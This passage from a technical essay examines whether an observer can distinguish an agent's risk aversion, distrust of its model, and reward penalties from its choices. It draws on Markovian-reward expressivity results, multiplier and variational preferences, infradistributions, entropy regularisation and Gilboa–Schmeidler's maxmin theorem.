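Under the best policy, winning and losing are equally good, so the penalty is zero and $R'$ is the money. A risk-neutral agent with that reward values all three policies at 5, whereas the robust agent strictly prefers the coin-tossing policy. No other reward on states and actions can reproduce that preference while keeping the other two policies tied, because the coin-tossing policy's expected return is always the average of theirs.

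This distinction matters for reading the impossibility results, which mostly concern rankings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which tasks a Markovian reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can express. They count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly. They show that if an agent has several rewards and judges each policy by the reward on which that policy does worst, no single Markovian reward gives the same ranking unless one of the original rewards is the lowest for every policy. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same standard because training often fails to find the best policy, and a reward that ranks mediocre policies correctly still pushes the learner in the right direction.

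That is a good reason for someone who wants to train an agent. But an observer who wants to explain an agent already has its policy and cannot see how it ranks the alternatives, so they need only a reward that makes that policy best. Skalse and Abate agree that the problem is nearly trivial by this weaker standard. They prove that any policy that picks a single action in each state is best under some Markovian reward, by giving a reward of 0 for the chosen action and −1 for every other action.

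### Agents that remember what they have earned

A policy can also fail to pick one definite action in each state because it looks at the past. Lazzati and Metelli's choice between a sure 50 euros and a gamble for 150 or nothing is a case where this happens naturally. Suppose the gamble has even odds and the agent's utility is the square root of its total earnings:

| Earned so far | Play safe | Gamble |
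|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ | $\tfrac12\sqrt{150} \approx 6.12$ |
| 1,000 | $\sqrt{1050} \approx 32.40$ | $\tfrac12(\sqrt{1150}+\sqrt{1000}) \approx 32.77$ |

The agent plays safe when it is poor and gambles when it is rich. If the state doesn't record its wealth, the agent is taking different actions in the same state. A reward that depends only on the state and action is the same for the gamble whether the agent is rich or poor. A risk-neutral agent with such a reward therefore makes the same choice in both cases, unless the reward makes it exactly indifferent. An indifferent agent might gamble only when rich, but its reward wouldn't explain why.

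The obstacle exists in only one direction. A risk-neutral agent in an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that depends only on the state, and an agent with square-root utility will follow that policy if its reward is $R_\pi$.

Lazzati and Metelli also ask how much an agent can lose by ignoring its past rewards. In their example, the agent first receives a random reward of 1 or 0. It then reaches the same state either way, and chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble for 1 or 0. On a utility scale from 0 to 4, they claim a gap of 0.5 between the best policy overall and the best policy that ignores past rewards. But in their proof they choose one of the utilities by solving an equation that has no real solution, and the approximate value they use, 2.6, gives a gap of only about 0.40.

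The claim is still close to correct, because we can bring the gap as close to 0.5 as we like by changing the numbers in the same layout. Suppose the gamble has even odds, and total earnings of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have utilities of 0, 1.99, 2, 2.01 and 3.99. After earning 1, the agent should gamble, for an expected utility of 2.995 rather than 2.01. After earning nothing, it should play safe, for 1.99 rather than 1. This policy has an expected utility of about 2.49, and no policy that ignores earnings gets more than 2.00.

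Such a utility is unusual because it barely rises between 0.5 and 1.5 but rises steeply on either side. The loss is smaller for more ordinary risk attitudes. For example, the agent with square-root utility might be equally likely to arrive with 1,000 euros or with none. Its best policy is then worth as much to it as a sure 397 euros, and always playing safe is worth a sure 390. A reward on states and actions could therefore come close to what the agent achieves here and still get half of its choices wrong.

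### What the theorem on Markovian rewards covers

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about risk aversion. If two rewards rank all infinite courses of events in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the return under one is an affine function of the return under the other, so the two returns differ only in scale and zero point. Therefore, no Markovian reward has a return equal to the square root, the logarithm or any other standard risk-averse utility of the original return.

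Suppose, for example, that three actions are always available and give rewards of 0, 4 and 10. By mixing 0s and 10s in a suitable order, the agent can make its discounted return exactly equal to that of an endless series of 4s. The condition on the discount factor is needed here because a smaller factor would put some of the totals in between out of reach. Any reward function that ranks all courses of events the same way must keep this tie, so it must place the middle value exactly 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Taking the square root of each reward breaks the tie because it puts the middle value at $2/\sqrt{10}$, about 63% of the way.

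The theorem is about how an agent ranks courses of events, including many it would never choose and some that cannot happen in its environment. It does not by itself prove that anyone will ever see a risk-averse agent do something a risk-neutral agent would not. The 1,000-euro example shows that this can happen, because there the best policy itself depends on the past.

Exponential utility illustrates the difference. With $U(G) = -e^{-G/\theta}$ and no discounting, past earnings of 1,000 multiply the utility of every option by the same positive factor, $e^{-1000/\theta}$, so they never change the agent's choice. Its best action depends on the state and perhaps the time remaining. Once the state includes a clock, some Markovian reward makes a risk-neutral agent take the same actions. Yet Skalse and Abate prove that exponential utility, among others, is inexpressible.

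They also mention an exception. A Markovian reward can represent any utility of the return if the environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, and the agent earns nothing more after reaching the end of a branch. They set this case aside because whoever writes the reward would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward would stop working in a different one. These drawbacks are serious for someone designing an agent, but they matter less to an observer of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann assume, who knows the environment perfectly.

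### Putting the past into the state

The tree works because each state implicitly records how the agent got there, and an observer can bring this about in any environment. Lazzati and Metelli describe the method, which comes from earlier work by Bäuerle and Rieder. Replace each state $s$ by a pair $(s, y)$, where $y$ is what the agent has earned so far. Pay nothing until the end, and then pay the utility of the total. Without discounting, one can equally pay the increase in utility as it happens:

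$$R_U\big((s,y),a\big) = U\big(y + R(s,a)\big) - U(y)$$

Over a course of events these payments add up to $U(G) - U(0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. A risk-neutral agent with this reward maximises expected utility, so it makes the same choices as the risk-averse agent. With 1,000 euros in hand, for instance, the sure 50 adds about 0.78 to utility and the gamble adds 1.14 on average, so the agent gambles. With discounting, the enlarged state must also include the time, since the same payment adds less to the return when it comes later.

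So the translation succeeds again, but it has to keep track of the running total, and Lazzati and Metelli note that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps adds one of two amounts, and no two sequences give the same total, there are $2^{20}$ totals, or about a million. Whole-number payments produce far fewer totals, since many sequences then share one.

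The observer has a harder problem than the designer. Using the pair $(s,y)$ requires knowing what the agent has earned, but the reward is what the observer wants to find out. As Lazzati and Metelli point out, the observer would have to record the entire sequence of past states and actions instead. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about 100 million such sequences of length five. Lazzati and Metelli also question whether an assumption about behaviour that seemed realistic for the original states remains realistic for the enlarged ones.

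A reward defined on whole histories also explains less about the agent. It can assign unrelated values to the same action in the same state at different times, and it can fit any policy that depends on the past, whatever the reason for the dependence.

### Model sets that link different states

The fee of 2 relied on an adversary who treats each action separately, but many doubts apply to several actions at once. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether a coin is biased has the same doubt on every toss.

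Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the agent doesn't know which. It watches one toss and then chooses between a sure 4, a bet that pays 10 on heads and a bet that pays 10 on tails. If the agent thinks somebody may swap the coin between tosses, the first toss is worthless as evidence. Each bet then has a worst-case expected payoff of 1, so the agent takes the sure 4. If it knows the coin stays the same, it can bet on whichever side came up first. It then wins with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ under either bias, which raises the worst-case expected payoff to 8.2.

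The second agent has a linked model set, and its policy depends on a toss that the current state may not record. When it doesn't, no reward on states and actions makes a risk-neutral agent strictly prefer heads after one history and tails after the other. The observer can repair this failure as before, by recording the first toss in the state. In general, though, the recursive equation behind the translated reward no longer holds, because the worst model for one decision may not be the worst for the next, and the penalties can't be worked out one action at a time. Linked sets also make planning harder for the agent. According to *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), finding the best robust policy is intractable in general but takes only polynomial time when the model set is separate for each state.

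### Agents that prefer to toss a coin

The translation can fail even when the model set is separate for each state, if the set links the actions within a state. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) calls sets that are separate for each state s-rectangular and treats (s,a)-rectangular sets as a special case.

An urn contains red and black balls, and the share of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can take a bet that pays 10 if a red ball is drawn, a bet that pays 10 if a black ball is drawn, or a sure 4. Each bet has a worst-case expected value of 3, so the robust agent prefers the 4 to either bet. But if it tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The coin toss is therefore worth 5, and the agent strictly prefers it to all three definite actions. The coin helps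 because both bets concern the same urn, whose contents the adversary has to fix before the toss. If each colour had its own urn, the adversary could make both bets bad, and the coin wouldn't help. Mai and Jaillet note that the corresponding step in the algebra, minimising over models separately for each action, is valid only if the set of models is (s,a)-rectangular.

Doubts about the reward can have the same effect. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that an agent that is robust to errors in its reward solves the same problem as an agent whose objective has an extra term for how it spreads its choices. Suppose two actions each have a nominal reward of 5, and the pair of true rewards may lie anywhere within a Euclidean distance of 1 from that pair. Either action alone has a worst case of 4. An even mixture has a worst case of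 $5 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.29$, because errors within that distance can lower one reward by 1 but can lower both equally by at most $1/\sqrt{2}$.

A risk-neutral agent never strictly prefers to randomise, because the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markovian reward makes "play each with equal probability" the only best policy. For the urn, a translated reward can at best assign both bets a value of 5, which leaves the risk-neutral agent indifferent between them. Tossing a coin, as the robust agent does, is then one of the best policies, but so is betting on red every time.

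This last failure depends on the assumption that the agent always picks a best action. An entropy-regularised agent that values two bets equally chooses them equally often, so it can't bet on red every time. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, some reward makes that policy the only best one for such an agent. If the observer believes that agents choose in this noisy way, the observer can no longer tell from the robust agent's randomising that it is robust.

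## When risk aversion and distrust of the model give the same choices

The observer had to change the risk-neutral agent's reward to make it imitate a robust one, for instance by adding a penalty for gambling. For one widely used pair of attitudes, the reward doesn't need to change. An agent with exponential utility that trusts its model gives every policy the same value as an agent with linear utility that distrusts the model in a particular, gradual way.

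### The variational formula

Let $X$ be the payoff of a gamble or the return of a whole policy, let $P$ be the nominal model, and let $Q$ be any other model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \sum_{\omega} Q(\omega) \log \frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, positive if they differ, and infinite if $Q$ gives some probability to an outcome that $P$ rules out. For any positive number $\theta$,

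$$-\theta \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-X/\theta}\big] = \min_{Q} \Big( \mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \theta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) \Big)$$

The left side is the certainty equivalent of $X$ for an agent that trusts $P$ and has the utility $-e^{-X/\theta}$. This is the sure payment that the agent likes exactly as much as $X$. The right side is the value of $X$ to an agent with linear utility that imagines an adversary choosing the model. The adversary may pick any model, but must add $\theta$ to the agent's payoff for each unit of divergence from $P$. A small $\theta$ means strong risk aversion on the left. On the right, it means a small penalty for departing from $P$, and hence strong distrust of $P$.

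The proof takes a few lines. Let $Z = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{-X/\theta}]$ and define a tilted model that gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

$$Q^*(\omega) = \frac{P(\omega)\, e^{-X(\omega)/\theta}}{Z}$$

Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q^*)$ and rearranging gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \theta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = -\theta \log Z + \theta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q,Q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero at $Q = Q^*$. The remaining term, $-\theta \log Z$, is the left side of the formula.

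Take the original gamble, which pays 10 or 0 at even odds, and set $\theta = 10$. For the risk-averse agent, $Z = \tfrac12(e^{-1} + 1) \approx 0.684$, so the gamble is worth $-10 \log 0.684 \approx 3.80$. For the distrustful agent, the adversary lowers the win probability to $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.27$. The expected payoff is then 2.69, the compensation is 1.11, and the total is again 3.80. Both agents value a sure 4 at 4, because no change of probabilities can lower a certain payment, so both play safe. The values agree for any other $\theta$ as well:

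| $\theta$ | Worst-case win probability | Expected payoff | Compensation | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 1.64 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.69 | 1.11 | 3.80 |
| 15 | 0.34 | 3.39 | 0.79 | 4.18 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Once $\theta$ passes about 12.2, the gamble is worth more than 4 and both agents take it.

This match is closer than the one from the translated reward, because the two agents also rank all the policies they reject in the same order. They choose the same policies for every reward, so they are a single planner under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition. Even an observer who knew the agent's reward, and could change it and watch again, would not learn whether the agent dislikes risk or distrusts the model.

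### From control theory to Markov decision processes

QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online economics lecture, traces the exponential objective to engineering work on risk-sensitive control that Jacobson started in 1973 and Whittle extended. A controller steers a system disturbed by random shocks, which usually follow a normal distribution. Tilting a normal distribution changes its mean but not its variance. If $X$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, its value to either agent is $\mu - s^2/(2\theta)$, and its worst-case mean is $\mu - s^2/\theta$. The value is halfway between the nominal mean and the worst-case mean because the compensation makes up half of the loss. With a mean and standard deviation of 5, as in the gamble, and $\theta = 10$, the value is 3.75 and the worst-case mean is 2.5. A risk-sensitive controller therefore acts like a player in a game against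 an opponent who pushes every shock in a harmful direction and incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the push.

The economists Hansen and Sargent started from distrust of the model. In 2001 they proposed the right side of the formula as a criterion for people who have a best guess about the economy but don't fully believe it. They called these multiplier preferences. $\theta$ can be read as the Lagrange multiplier on a limit on how wrong the model may be.

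Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, carried the equivalence over to Markov decision processes with a finite number of steps and no discounting. An agent with exponential utility can work out the certainty equivalent of its total cost backwards, one step at a time, and the variational formula applies at each step. The result is a robust agent whose adversary chooses the transition probabilities in every state and pays for the divergence at every step. Osogami proves that the two agents have the same best action in every state, whatever the costs and probabilities are. (The printed formulas give the penalty a weight of $\gamma$, the coefficient of the cost in the exponential. By the paper's own definitions the weight should be $1/\gamma$.)

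With discounting, the two agents still make the same choices if both discount the value of the next state and apply the formula afresh at each step. But the risk-averse agent no longer maximises the expected exponential utility of its total discounted return. Instead, it is averse to the uncertainty about future value at each step, a type of preference that economists associate with Kreps and Porteus.

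The harsher kind of robust planner, which takes the worst model in a fixed set, has a trusting twin too. The robust agent in the first example considered win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. Those are exactly the models that make neither outcome more than 1.4 times as likely as the nominal model does. Osogami proves that an agent with such a model set acts like one that trusts the nominal model but averages only over the worst part of the distribution, in this case the worst $1/1.4 = 5/7$. That part contains the entire losing half and another 3/14 of probability from the winning half, so its average is

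$$\frac{(3/14) \times 10}{5/7} = 3$$

which is the robust agent's value for the gamble. This average is known as conditional value at risk. It isn't an expected utility, but it is a recognised way of being averse to risk, and many banks and researchers use it. Over several steps, Osogami's agent takes the average anew at each step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, consider the conditional value at risk of the total cost instead, and show that it equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors that fit within a given error budget. A more recent paper, *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023), takes up the equivalence together with methods for learning such policies from samples.

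### Lotteries with known odds

All of this assumes that the agent treats every chance event alike, but people often trust some odds more than others. In an experiment that Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they strictly prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture. Indifference between the colours suggests a probability of one half in both urns, so an expected-utility agent with one probability model would have no reason to prefer either urn.

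Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that an observer who sees only choices between gambles with unstated odds cannot distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility. An earlier version of the paper, Strzalecki (2008), gives an example of two agents who make the same choice between any two such gambles. One has the utility $-e^{-x}$ and trusts its model, and the other has linear utility and distrusts the model with $\theta = 1$. Strzalecki notes that an economist who estimates how much people would gain from removing model uncertainty will therefore get an answer that depends on which description the economist picks.

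The two attitudes can also share the work. Besides the pure cases at $\theta = 10$, consider an agent with the utility $u(x) = -\log(1 + e^{-x/10})$, which is mildly concave, and a $\theta$ of 1 on that utility scale. Applying the exponential transformation to $u$ gives $-(1 + e^{-x/10})$, which differs from $-e^{-x/10}$ only by a constant. So this agent, too, values the original gamble at 3.80. Now offer each agent a lottery with the same payoffs whose even odds it fully trusts:

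| Agent | Gamble with distrusted odds | Lottery with trusted odds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, no distrust | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Some of each | 3.80 | 4.25 |
| Distrustful, linear utility | 3.80 | 5.00 |

Given a choice between the trusted lottery and a sure 4, the purely risk-averse agent takes the 4 and the other two take the lottery.

Strzalecki's theorem makes this general. It covers agents that choose among options whose payoffs may depend both on uncertain events and on lotteries with stated odds, and it lists conditions on choices that hold if and only if the agent has multiplier preferences. The most important condition is Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options pay the same whenever some event doesn't happen, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what they pay then. When all the conditions hold, the agent's choices determine its best-guess model completely and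 its utility up to scale and zero point. They also determine $\theta$ once the scale of utility is chosen, since doubling every utility doubles $\theta$.

An experimenter can measure risk aversion first and then distrust of the model. The sure amount the agent accepts in place of a bet with known odds gives the curvature of its utility. The agent usually accepts less in place of the same bet with unknown odds, and once the curvature is known, the experimenter can calculate $\theta$ from the difference. Strzalecki adds that a utility with several shape parameters requires several bets with known odds.

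The method depends on the agent believing the stated odds. A person who values the "fair" lottery at 3.80 may dislike risk, or may suspect that the lottery is rigged. Strzalecki also proves a version of the theorem without objective odds, using two sources of uncertainty that the agent may treat differently. But this version measures only how much more cautious the agent is about one source than the other, so an agent that distrusts both equally would appear merely averse to risk.

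### Savings that fit many degrees of distrust

Economic data can leave a similar ambiguity between distrust and impatience. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) models a consumer who has an uncertain income, saves at a fixed rate of return, and fears that the model of that income is wrong. The paper estimates this model from American consumption and investment between 1970 and 1996, but these data couldn't determine both the discount factor and the degree of distrust. A consumer who worries that income will disappoint saves more as a precaution, while a less patient consumer saves less. These effects cancel exactly along a curve of pairs of discount factor and degree of distrust, so every pair on the curve fits the data equally well.

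Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, state the curve explicitly:

$$\hat\beta(\sigma) = \frac{1}{R} + \frac{\sigma \eta^2}{R - 1}$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the discount factor, $R$ is the gross return on savings, and $\eta^2$ is the variance of the shocks to the marginal value of consumption. The robustness parameter $\sigma$ is zero for a consumer that trusts the model and negative for one that doesn't (it equals $-2/\theta$ in the notation of the variational formula). The result holds if the trusting consumer's discount factor is $1/R$ and the distrust isn't too strong. With the illustrative values in QuantEcon's lecture, $1/R = 0.9971$ and $\eta^2 = 0.01$, a consumer with $\sigma = -0.0001$ needs a discount factor of about 0.9968 to choose the same consumption and investment as a trusting consumer with 0.9971 after every history of income.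 A companion lecture, QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model*, builds an economy of such consumers, who disagree about the process that generates their income but save in the same way.

Asset prices distinguish pairs that fit the savings data equally well. A distrustful consumer values an asset under the worst-case model, so an asset that does badly in the outcomes the consumer fears has to offer a higher average return. Hansen, Sargent and Wang express this as an extra factor in the pricing formula, the ratio of each outcome's probability under the worst-case model to its probability under the nominal one. If the worst-case model shifts a shock's mean by $v$ standard deviations, the standard deviation of this factor is $\sqrt{e^{v^2} - 1}$, which is about 0.1 when $v = 0.1$. Small doubts can therefore look like strong risk aversion in market prices. Hansen and colleagues used market returns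 to choose among the pairs.

Prices distinguish distrust from impatience here, but not from risk aversion. For any given $\sigma$, a consumer with the matching exponential attitude to risk values each plan as the distrustful consumer does, and so would pay the same price for each asset.

Hansen, Sargent and Wang treat a degree of distrust as plausible if a statistician who compares the likelihoods of the nominal and worst-case models would pick the wrong one reasonably often. In the gamble at $\theta = 10$, the statistician has to distinguish a win probability of 0.5 from one of 0.27. The error rate is about 14% after 20 independent rounds and below 1% after 100. If an agent has watched the gamble 100 times and still values it at 3.80, risk aversion seems the more natural explanation, although the agent's choices fit either explanation.

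### Variational preferences and infradistributions

The multiplier rule and the maxmin rule are both special cases of variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006:

$$V(X) = \min_Q \Big( \mathbb{E}_Q[u(X)] + c(Q) \Big)$$

The penalty $c(Q)$ can be any suitably continuous convex function whose lowest value is zero. For a maxmin agent, the penalty is zero inside its model set and infinite outside. For an expected-utility agent, it is zero for the agent's one model and infinite for all others. For multiplier preferences, it is $\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$. Under further conditions, choices that include lotteries with known odds can determine the penalty.

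Relative entropy is the only penalty that an observer can replace with a more concave utility in an expected-utility formula. Strzalecki proves this, along with the converse that only an exponential transformation of utility can be replaced with a penalty. The argument starts by adding the same amount $k$ to every payoff on the utility scale. This raises each $\mathbb{E}_Q[u(X)]$ by $k$ and leaves the penalties the same, so the agent's choice can't change. An expected-utility agent shares this property only if the transformation is exponential or linear. The agent with square-root utility in the first example gambled once we added 100 to every payoff, so no penalty on models can make an agent with linear utility act that way.

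Risk aversion and distrust of the model can still be exchanged for some agents that start from a set of models. Strzalecki shows that an agent whose penalty is $\theta$ times the divergence from the nearest model in a set $\mathcal{Q}$ makes the same choices as a maxmin agent with the same set and an extra exponential layer of risk aversion. If the set contains win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 and $\theta = 10$, both agents value the gamble at about 2.10. The maxmin agent applies exponential utility at a win probability of 0.3. The other agent has linear utility, but it evaluates the gamble at a win probability of 0.14 and adds a penalty term of 0.74 for the divergence from 0.3.

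The full version of infra-Bayesianism uses almost the same rule. Diffractor and Vanessa call a set of beliefs an infradistribution, and they call the basic kind, a convex set of probability distributions, "crisp". A non-crisp infradistribution is a set of pairs $(m, b)$, where $m$ assigns weights to outcomes and $b$ is a nonnegative constant. The agent values $X$ at the minimum of $\mathbb{E}_m[X] + b$ over the pairs, where $\mathbb{E}_m$ is the sum of payoffs times weights. If the weights in each relevant pair add up to 1, the constant is a variational penalty. The pairs $(Q, \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P))$ give multiplier preferences. An infra-Bayesian agent with linear utility can therefore agree with an ordinary Bayesian with exponential utility about the value of every policy.

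Unlike variational preferences, infradistributions allow weights that don't add up to 1. Such weights come from the update rule. Suppose one model gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads, a second gives it 0.4, and the agent's plan earns 1 on tails. After the coin lands heads, the agent must still rank its remaining options as it would have before the toss. It therefore keeps a total weight of 0.8 and a constant of 0.2 for the first model, and a total weight of 0.4 and a constant of 0.6 for the second. Each constant is what the plan was expected to earn from tails under that model. The theory then rescales these pairs, which doesn't affect the ranking. If every payoff after heads now rises by $k$, an option's value rises by $0.8k$ under the first model but only $0.4k$ under the second, so a different model may become the worst one and the agent's choice may change.

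### Agents that spread their choices

The variational formula also applies to an agent's own randomness. The bonus that an entropy-regularised agent earns for spreading its choices amounts to a penalty for concentrating them. Suppose the agent chooses among $n$ actions with rewards $r(a)$, and pays $\lambda$ times the divergence of its policy $\pi$ from the uniform distribution. Its objective then equals a worst case over altered rewards:

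$$\sum_a \pi(a) r(a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \text{uniform}) = \inf_{\Delta} \sum_a \pi(a)\big(r(a) - \Delta(a)\big)$$

An adversary reduces the reward of each action by $\Delta(a)$, or raises it if $\Delta(a)$ is negative. The adversary must keep the average of $e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda}$ over the actions at or below 1, so it has to raise some rewards to cut another deeply.

Suppose two bets each have a reward of 5, and $\lambda = 1$. If the agent always bets on red, the adversary can cut that reward by almost $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ while raising the reward for black, which the agent never collects. This leaves about 4.31. The regularised agent's objective has the same value, because it subtracts the policy's divergence from uniform, which is $\log 2$. If the agent chooses each bet half the time, no permitted change lowers its average reward below 5. So an agent that likes variety and knows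 its reward has the same objective as one that doesn't care about variety but fears that an adversary will cut the reward of whatever it commits to.

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor extend their general theorem on uncertain rewards to uncertain transition probabilities, which add a term that depends on the values of the states. The equivalence between robustness and regularisation matters for inverse reinforcement learning because many methods assume that the agent is entropy-regularised. A reward recovered by one of these methods is also the centre of a set of rewards that a distrustful agent might be guarding against.

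Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, connect an entropy bonus to doubts about the transition probabilities, but their result requires changing the reward. To get a policy that is robust for a positive reward $r$, one trains the entropy-regularised agent on a reward built from the logarithm of $r$ and a bonus for actions whose next state is hard to predict. The agent then maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return under $r$. A policy that maximises this bound may not be the best robust policy, so an observer can't simply replace one description with the other, as they can with the variational formula.

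## What choices in more situations can settle

An agent that takes a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0 may have square-root utility, may distrust the odds, or may lose 2 whenever it gambles. That one choice fits all three explanations, but an observer can often tell them apart by changing the gamble and watching the agent choose again.

### Changing the prize and the evidence

Suppose the prize rises from 10 to 13 and everything else stays the same. The agent with square-root utility compares $\tfrac12\sqrt{13} \approx 1.80$ with 2 and chooses the safe option. The robust agent, which allows for win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, has a worst case of 3.9 and also chooses the safe option. The fee-paying agent values the gamble at $6.5 - 2 = 4.5$ and takes it.

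Suppose the prize is 10 again, but the agent has watched the gamble for a long time and considers only win probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55. The nominal probability is still one half, so the two agents that trust the nominal model still choose the safe option. The robust agent's worst case rises from 3 to 4.5, so it gambles.

| Situation | Square-root utility | Distrust of the odds | Fee of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
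| Prize 10, doubtful odds | safe | safe | safe |
| Prize 13, doubtful odds | safe | safe | gamble |
| Prize 10, better-known odds | safe | gamble | safe |

Two more choices distinguish these three agents, but not the families they come from. For example, a risk-neutral agent with a fee of 3 takes the safe option all three times, like the agent with square-root utility. An agent with utility $x^{0.7}$ gambles only when the prize is 13, like the agent with the fee of 2.

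The observer can learn more by finding the sure payment that each agent accepts in place of the gamble. For a prize $w$ and doubtful odds, this is $w/2 - 2$ for the fee-paying agent, $w/4$ for the agent with square-root utility and $0.3w$ for the robust agent. Only the fee-paying agent's payment isn't proportional to the prize, so the observer can detect the flat fee. But a trusting agent with utility $x^{0.576}$ would also accept $0.3w$ for every prize. The observer can separate this agent from the robust one by raising the losing payoff. If the gamble pays 10 or 4, the robust agent values it at 5.8 and the agent with utility $x^{0.576}$ at about 6.71, so only the second prefers it to a sure 6.

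A gamble that pays 5 whether the agent wins or loses can show whether the act of gambling itself affects the agent's reward, because the payoff is certain. An agent that cares only about money takes this gamble over a sure 4, whatever its attitude to risk. An agent that loses 2 units of reward whenever it gambles values the gamble at 3 and takes the 4. If the experimenter raises the gamble's payoff equally for both outcomes, this agent switches to the gamble at 6. The difference between 6 and the sure 4 gives the size of the penalty without any assumption about the agent's attitude to risk.

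### The reward has to stay fixed

These comparisons assume that the agent has the same reward in every situation. Suppose instead that a risk-neutral agent pays a fee of 2 in the original gamble, 2.6 when the prize is 13, and 0.5 when the odds are better known. It then values the three gambles at 3, 3.9 and 4.5, just as the robust agent does, so the observer again can't tell the two agents apart.

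Observing an agent in more situations cannot separate its risk attitude from its reward if the reward is free to vary. Any collection of situations is one larger environment, whose state records which situation the agent is in. The agent's behaviour across all the situations is a single policy for that environment, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, as does the reward for conformity, $R_\pi$. More situations help only if the observer assumes something that links the rewards in them.

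Some variation in the fee would be natural. A casino that always charges a fifth of the prize for entry follows one fixed rule, but charges 2 for a prize of 10 and 2.6 for a prize of 13. It is harder to see why the fee should fall to 0.5 when the agent learns more about the odds. The agent might dislike gambling on odds it doesn't understand, but it isn't clear how this differs from distrusting the odds, except that the observer has assigned the same trait to the reward instead of the planner. To exclude this explanation, the observer has to decide which features of a situation a reward may depend on.

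The observer also has to assume that the agent's attitude to uncertainty stays the same across situations, and that the agent revises its doubts in response to evidence. A robust agent that kept its original set of models after watching the gamble would choose the safe option all three times and look risk-averse.

Under these assumptions, behaviour can refute an explanation. Better evidence that the odds are even doesn't change which option a risk-neutral agent with a fixed reward prefers. If the agent switches from playing safe to gambling after seeing that evidence, the observer must reject either risk neutrality or the fixed reward, unless the agent was indifferent between the two options.

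### What a complete ranking fixes

Decision theorists have studied the best case, in which the observer knows how the agent ranks every conceivable option. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) studied this case for robust agents in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. In their theory, an option, or "act", assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. The states are events without stated odds, such as the colour of the next ball from an unfamiliar urn.

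They impose six conditions on the ranking:

- It is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous, so small enough changes in a mixture don't reverse a strict preference.
- If the agent likes what one act gives at least as much as what another gives in every state, it likes the first act at least as much (monotonicity).
- Mixing two acts with the same sure lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers (certainty-independence).
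- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either (uncertainty aversion).
- The agent isn't indifferent between all acts (non-degeneracy).

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the first five conditions hold if and only if the agent ranks acts by their worst-case expected utility over a closed, convex set of models. The utility is then unique up to scale and zero point. The model set is unique if and only if the sixth condition also holds, because any model set is consistent with the choices of an agent that is indifferent between all acts.

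The uniqueness proof starts with acts that give the same lottery in every state. These acts don't depend on the unknown odds, so the agent's ranking of them determines the utility. If two different model sets produced the same ranking of all acts, some act would have a lower worst-case value under one set than under the other. But the agent is indifferent between this act and some lottery that is the same in every state. That lottery has the same value under both sets, so the act must too, which is a contradiction.

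When the only states are winning and losing, two measurements are enough to find the set. If the agent has linear utility and values a bet that pays 10 on a win at 3, its lowest win probability is 0.3. If it also values a bet that pays 10 on a loss at 3, its highest win probability is 0.7.

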